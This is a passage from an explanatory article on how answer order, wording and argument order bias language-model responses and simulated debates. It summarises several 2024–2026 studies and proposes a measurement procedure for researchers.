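| Gemini, full list | 69% | 81% | 50% | 88% |
| GPT-4o mini, chat | 76% | 91% | 50% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini, full list | 82% | 98% | 50% | 87% |

In the one-winner task, both models in the chat format almost always chose the option that had just won. People did so only slightly more often than chance.

People responded to the results in the rare-loss task, even though they matched the baseline exactly. After B lost 10 points, people who had just chosen B were more likely to switch away from it than after a gain (33% against 22%). But people who had just chosen A were also more likely to switch to B (58% against 48%), so the two reactions roughly cancelled out. People were least sensitive to a rare result three rounds after it, then gradually became more sensitive again. The models reacted strongly in the next round and hardly at all after that.

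A simulation could therefore reproduce the average support for a policy and still be wrong about how people would respond to a new report or a bad week of news. But choosing between two buttons is very different from weighing arguments. The models in this experiment also date from 2024 and answered with a single letter. We can't assume that newer models are more faithful, since the order biases in *Query Timing* were stronger in newer ones. Because people have order effects too, a good simulation should have them in the same direction and at roughly the same size.

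### What simulated debates are good for

Language models are useful for generating arguments despite order effects. Someone preparing for a hearing on the car ban could ask simulated shopkeepers, bus drivers and wheelchair users for objections, run the discussion in several speaking orders, and pool the results. The speaking order may affect which objections appear in a given run, but a reader can judge each one on its merits. The number of agents who raise an objection is weak evidence of how common it is among people, because the agents share a model and repeat one another.

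Panels can also be useful when someone can check their answers. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the panel did better than the strong model alone in both speaking orders. A designer can try several orders on questions with known answers and keep the best one. A researcher simulating a town meeting has no known answers to check against, unless they also hold a real meeting.

The final vote is much less useful as a forecast of what people would decide. Averaging over speaking orders can reduce the effect of who spoke first, but it won't remove the model's drift towards its default view or its tendency to agree with the statement, because these can push the result the same way in every order. To justify the forecast, a researcher would have to give people and simulated people the same material in the same order and show that their positions change in similar ways.

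A longer debate can also make a simulated person's answer less representative of the real person, because more of it comes from the model's default. It is therefore a mistake to treat the final position as the person's considered view, even though we usually trust people's opinions more once they have heard the other side and had time to think. If the shopkeeper opposes the ban at the start and supports it ten rounds later, the council has not learned that real shopkeepers would change their minds. It may still need to answer her original objections.

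## How can a model's position be measured when order and wording move it?

A researcher can measure a model's position by asking the same question in several orders and wordings, then separating what stays the same in the answers from what changes. This reveals a fairly stable position on many questions, but when the model is nearly undecided, the order or wording can determine the answer.

The order of the possible answers matters too, and it is easier to study than the order of the arguments because it involves only a few words.

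### One question in two orders

Suppose we ask a model many times whether it approves of the car ban or opposes it. It approves 80% of the time when "approve" comes last in the question and 50% of the time when "approve" comes first. Then

average = (80 + 50) / 2 = 65%

position effect = (80 − 50) / 2 = 15 percentage points either way

Someone who tried only the first of these orders would see 80% approval without knowing how much of it came from the order. The model might approve the ban 80% of the time in either order, lean 65% towards it with a 15-point pull towards whichever option comes last, or be evenly split with a 30-point pull. Only testing the other order can distinguish these cases, because approval there would be 80%, 50% and 20% respectively.

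A common check is to reverse the question instead, asking "Do you approve of the ban?" and then "Do you oppose it?", with "Answer yes or no" after each. This doesn't reveal the cause either. The table shows how often two invented models give the answer that favours the ban. One tends to choose whichever option comes last, and the other tends to choose "no", which is the last option in both questions.

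| Question and options | Answer that favours the ban | Drawn to the last option | Drawn to the word "no" |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Approve? Yes or no | Yes | 50% | 50% |
| Oppose? Yes or no | No | 80% | 80% |
| Approve? No or yes | Yes | 80% | 50% |
| Oppose? No or yes | No | 50% | 80% |

The models look identical in the first two rows, which show the usual flipped question. We need the last two rows to tell them apart.

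### Crossing every feature of the question

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) applied this approach to twenty moral dilemmas on subjects such as assisted suicide and paying a ransom. The study sent 1.35 million requests to ten frontier models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, with different amounts of reasoning.

The four versions in the table still leave one ambiguity. A model that often answers "no" may tend towards the word itself or towards declining whatever the question proposes. Huang therefore also replaced the words with neutral labels, as in "A for yes or B for no", and swapped the labels. With two verbs, two labellings and two printed orders, each question has eight versions.

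Let Y be +1 if the answer means yes and −1 if it means no. Let V be +1 when the question says "approve" and −1 when it says "oppose". L is +1 when A stands for yes and −1 when B does, and O is +1 when the yes option comes first and −1 when it comes second. Averaging over the eight versions gives

verdict effect = average of Y

stance = average of V × Y

label effect = average of L × Y

position effect = average of O × Y

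If a model firmly approves, it answers yes to every "approve" question and no to every "oppose" question, so its stance is +1 and the other three averages are zero. If it always answers yes, its verdict effect is +1 and its stance is zero. If it always picks the first option, its position effect is +1 and the other averages are zero.

The table gives results for four models with reasoning switched off, averaged over 18 dilemmas. Several models refused the other two dilemmas, which were about veterinary care. The first column is the bias that the usual flipped question would show, and the next two columns add up to it, apart from rounding. Negative numbers mean a pull towards "no" or towards the last option.

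| Model | Yes/no bias | From the word or verdict | From printed order | Verdict effect with A and B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

A bias of −0.91 means that Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" about 95% of the time, whether the question said "approve" or "oppose". The verdict effect nearly vanished with neutral labels, so almost none of this bias was a preference for declining, although the neutral-label result rests on only 11 of the dilemmas. The largest apparent biases in the study were of this kind, caused almost entirely by wording and printed order.

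GPT-5.6 Luna shows the reverse. It looks nearly unbiased on the flipped question, but with neutral labels it chose the answer meaning yes about 71% of the time, even though half the questions asked whether it approved and half whether it opposed. Reordering the options cannot reveal this bias, because the model favors the answer meaning yes wherever it appears.

However, the +0.42 depends on how Huang flipped the question. The main experiment changed a single verb. When a follow-up rewrote the whole question around the opposite action, Luna's verdict effect fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. It is therefore safer to attribute the effect to the combination of this model and this style of question than to a general habit of agreeing.

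### Is there a stable position underneath?

Huang also measured each model's position using ratings instead of yes-or-no answers. The models rated how acceptable each of a dilemma's two courses of action was, on scales of 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The wording varied, and so did which end of the scale meant "acceptable". The difference between the two ratings gave a score between −1 and +1. Differences between dilemmas accounted for 79% to 97% of the variance in these scores, depending on the model and its settings, so the models clearly distinguished the dilemmas despite the changes in wording.

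In a third version, the models said in their own words what they would do, and two other models separately classified each reply. Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5% of about 23,000 replies and never assigned opposite decisions to the same reply. The resulting positions correlated closely with the rating scale, with a median of 0.87 across the model configurations. The yes-or-no answers correlated with it equally well once Huang averaged them over the different forms.

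This is good evidence that something more stable underlies the individual answers. But a correlation measures how similarly a model ranks the dilemmas in each format, so it would not change if one format moved every answer equally far towards "approve". The study also kept the text of each dilemma the same, so it is evidence that positions can survive a change in how the model answers, but not that they would survive reordering the arguments or ten rounds of debate.

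The format mattered most when a model was close to undecided. Huang describes this with an S-curve in which the form of the question shifts the model's position by a fixed amount, m:

probability of approving = 1 / (1 + exp(−(stance ± m) / s))

The smaller s is, the more strongly a slight leaning determines the model's answer. If m = 0.1 and s = 0.2, the two forms of the question produce 62% and 38% approval at a stance of zero, a gap of 24 points, but 99% and 97% at a stance of 0.8. A test made up of easy questions could therefore make any model look unbiased. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, showed almost no overall bias, but few of the dilemmas left it undecided, and the fitted curves suggested that its biases towards "no" and towards the first option were cancelling out.

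In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, for every pairing of seven principles such as fairness and loyalty. They tested each model on six sets of examples and reversed the order within each pair. In 26 of the 30 cases, this changed the model's ranking of the principles or whether it had a consistent ranking at all. One of Grok's rankings almost completely reversed. A full ranking of seven items is easy to change, since one close pair can alter it, and the models answered without reasoning. Still, measuring a model's moral priorities in only one order would usually have given a different result from measuring them in the other.

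### Does reasoning remove the effect?

Asking a model to reason often reduces these biases but does not reliably remove them. In Huang's study, reasoning moved the yes/no bias 0.70 closer to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.31 closer for Haiku 4.5. But for GPT-5.4 mini, the bias was +0.01 without reasoning, +0.19 with a little and +0.11 with more.

The total can also hide changes in its parts. GPT-5.6 Luna's yes/no bias stayed at about −0.08 at every level of reasoning, while its verdict effect fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning cut the pull towards the last option from −0.13 to −0.02, but the pull towards "no" remained. Some of that drop may not be due to reasoning. Huang ran the maximum setting about two weeks after the others, and a related measure of the model's order effect had roughly halved over seven weeks although the model's name had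 not changed.

Asking a model to reason doesn't guarantee that it will. At the low setting, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning in 96.5% of calls. A researcher who compares "reasoning" with "no reasoning" should check how much reasoning the model wrote.

Older results also indicate that reasoning first doesn't eliminate order effects. In *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?* (2024), GPT-4o reasoned before classifying variables for a causal analysis, and its answer changed for 65.7% of the variables when the options were reordered. Agreement between the two orders was only slightly better than chance, but without a repeat run in the same order, we can't tell how much of the disagreement was noise.

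Reasoning can also replace one bias with another. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) described each situation in two ways, so that doing nothing led to opposite results. In one version, a friend will put down an injured deer only if you ask, and in the other, the friend will do it unless you object. Gemma-3-12B chose to do nothing in both versions in 55% of the situations. Prompting models to weigh moral principles before answering made them more consistent, but sometimes also made them more likely to intervene in both versions. Showing that a model chooses to do nothing in both versions less often is therefore not enough to show that it has a steadier view.

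### A procedure for a simulated reasoner

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether two arguments about the car ban would change a simulated shopkeeper's mind. The following steps separate the effect of the arguments from most other possible causes of a change.

| Step | What it rules out | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask in a fresh context each time | Influence from earlier questions and answers | Sending the shopkeeper's description with every request |
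| Repeat each request | Mistaking chance for a change of mind | Every repeat multiplies the number of requests |
| Ask before and after the arguments, in separate contexts | Mistaking her starting view for the arguments' effect | One extra condition |
| Replace the arguments with irrelevant text of equal length | Mistaking the effect of length for persuasion | One extra condition, and text that is truly irrelevant |
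| Present the arguments in both orders | Mistaking a good place for a good argument | Twice the runs with arguments, and far more with longer lists |
| Reverse the answer options and flip the question | A pull towards one place or word | Four times the runs |
| Report the range with the average | Hiding a disagreement between orders | A slightly longer report |

This makes four contexts (nothing added, irrelevant text and the two orders), each with four forms of the question. With 50 repeats, the researcher sends 800 requests and gets 200 answers per context. Each percentage then has a margin of error of up to 7 points, and a gap of less than about 10 points between two contexts could be chance. Here are some invented results:

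| Context | Support for the ban |
|---|---:|
| Nothing added | 30% |
| Irrelevant text | 35% |
| For, then against | 43% |
| Against, then for | 57% |

The researcher should report that support averaged 50% after the arguments, with 43% in one order and 57% in the other. The arguments raised average support by 15 points compared with irrelevant text, and their order moved support 7 points above or below the 50% average.

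A fresh context can be hard to get because the software used to send a question may add its own text. Huang found that Anthropic's command-line program, by default, wrapped each question in a 17,766-character prompt about software engineering. Sending requests directly to the developer's programming interface avoids this. The researcher should also record the date and repeat some of the questions later, because a model can change while keeping the same name.

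Measuring a model's position requires both repeating each question and changing the order of its options. In *The Order Effect* (2025), Guan, Roosta and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini whether a son who builds Lego castles or a daughter who designs Lego gardens is smarter. They asked once in each order, in separate sessions, and the model chose whichever child came first. A model choosing at random would do this a quarter of the time, so one run per order can't rule out chance. Repeating a question in only one order can also mislead. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023), a GPT model gave the same answer almost every time to some survey questions, but for a third of those questions the answers were no longer nearly unanimous when the researchers reversed the options. In Huang's ratings, repeated sampling typically accounted for only about 10% of the inconsistency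 between versions of a question, and changes in form accounted for the rest.

The right balance between repeats and wordings depends on what the researcher measures. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, collected 100 answers from each of 12 models to each of 10 prompts. Prompts explained 36% of the variance in the ideas' originality but only 4% of the variance in the number of ideas. Variation within a model explained 34% of the variance in number. A small pilot can show whether to spend money on more repeats or more wordings.

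Irrelevant text may still affect how a model plays a simulated person. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found that changing one part of a prompt can alter what the model assumes about things the prompt leaves out. If the filler is an article about yacht maintenance, the model may start playing a wealthier shopkeeper. Using several unrelated texts makes it less likely that one such association determines the result.

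A list of n items has n! possible orders, so for longer lists researchers usually test a random sample of them. Another option is to rotate the list, moving the first item to the end each time, so that six runs put each of six arguments in every position once. Rotation leaves most arguments next to the same neighbours, so random orders are better if one argument might affect how the model reads the next. Neither method is suitable when the order carries information.

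Differences in wording also need to be controlled. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) compared fifty wordings of a request to choose between two items. The wordings differed in how strongly they favoured the first option, and one that favoured it for names tended to do so for cities too. Averaging a few paraphrases can therefore leave a bias in place if they all favour the same position. Reversing the options under each wording cancels it. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh extend the comparison of prompts to simulated survey respondents. They list the prompts a reasonable researcher might have used, run them all, and calculate how much of the variation comes from choices such as the model, the persona and the framing.

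### What averaging can and cannot fix

Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, tested averaging answers across prompts with GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. The models had to say which of two sets of items, such as countries, was more similar to a third. According to Columbia Business School's *No Matter the Question, ChatGPT wants to be First* (2025), the models picked the first option in 64.29% of 64,800 trials. Combining answers from prompts with randomised order, labels and framing reduced the share to 50.01% for the GPT models and 50.06% for Llama. Telling the models that the order was random did not remove the bias.

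The fall to 50% follows almost automatically from averaging. If each set comes first in half the prompts, a preference for the first option helps both sets equally and drops out of the combined answer. Averaging is therefore a dependable way to cancel the bias, but a share of 50% doesn't show that the combined answers are right.

An average can also describe a position that the model never takes. Suppose a model compares three policies, X, Y and Z, in pairs, and we ask about each pair in both orders:

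| How often it prefers | Original order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| X to Y | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Y to Z | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| X to Z | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Resulting ranking | X, Y, Z | Z, Y, X | X, Z, Y |

The averaged ranking is coherent, but the model doesn't give it in either order. Wasson and colleagues found this in real data. When they averaged over both orders and all six sets of examples, four of the five models appeared to share a sensible moral ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least serious. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from individual sets. The report should therefore include the range along with the average.

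Averaging removes the order effect from the researcher's estimate but leaves the model unchanged. In the car-ban example, the estimate is 65%, but an assistant that always lists "approve" last will approve 80% of the time. For a deployed system, the result for the order it uses may matter more than the average.

An application could instead ask in both orders and accept the answer only if the two runs agree. If the model approved 80% of the time in one order and 50% in the other, and the runs were independent, both would approve 40% of the time and both would oppose 10%. A person would have to decide the other half, and every question would take two runs instead of one.
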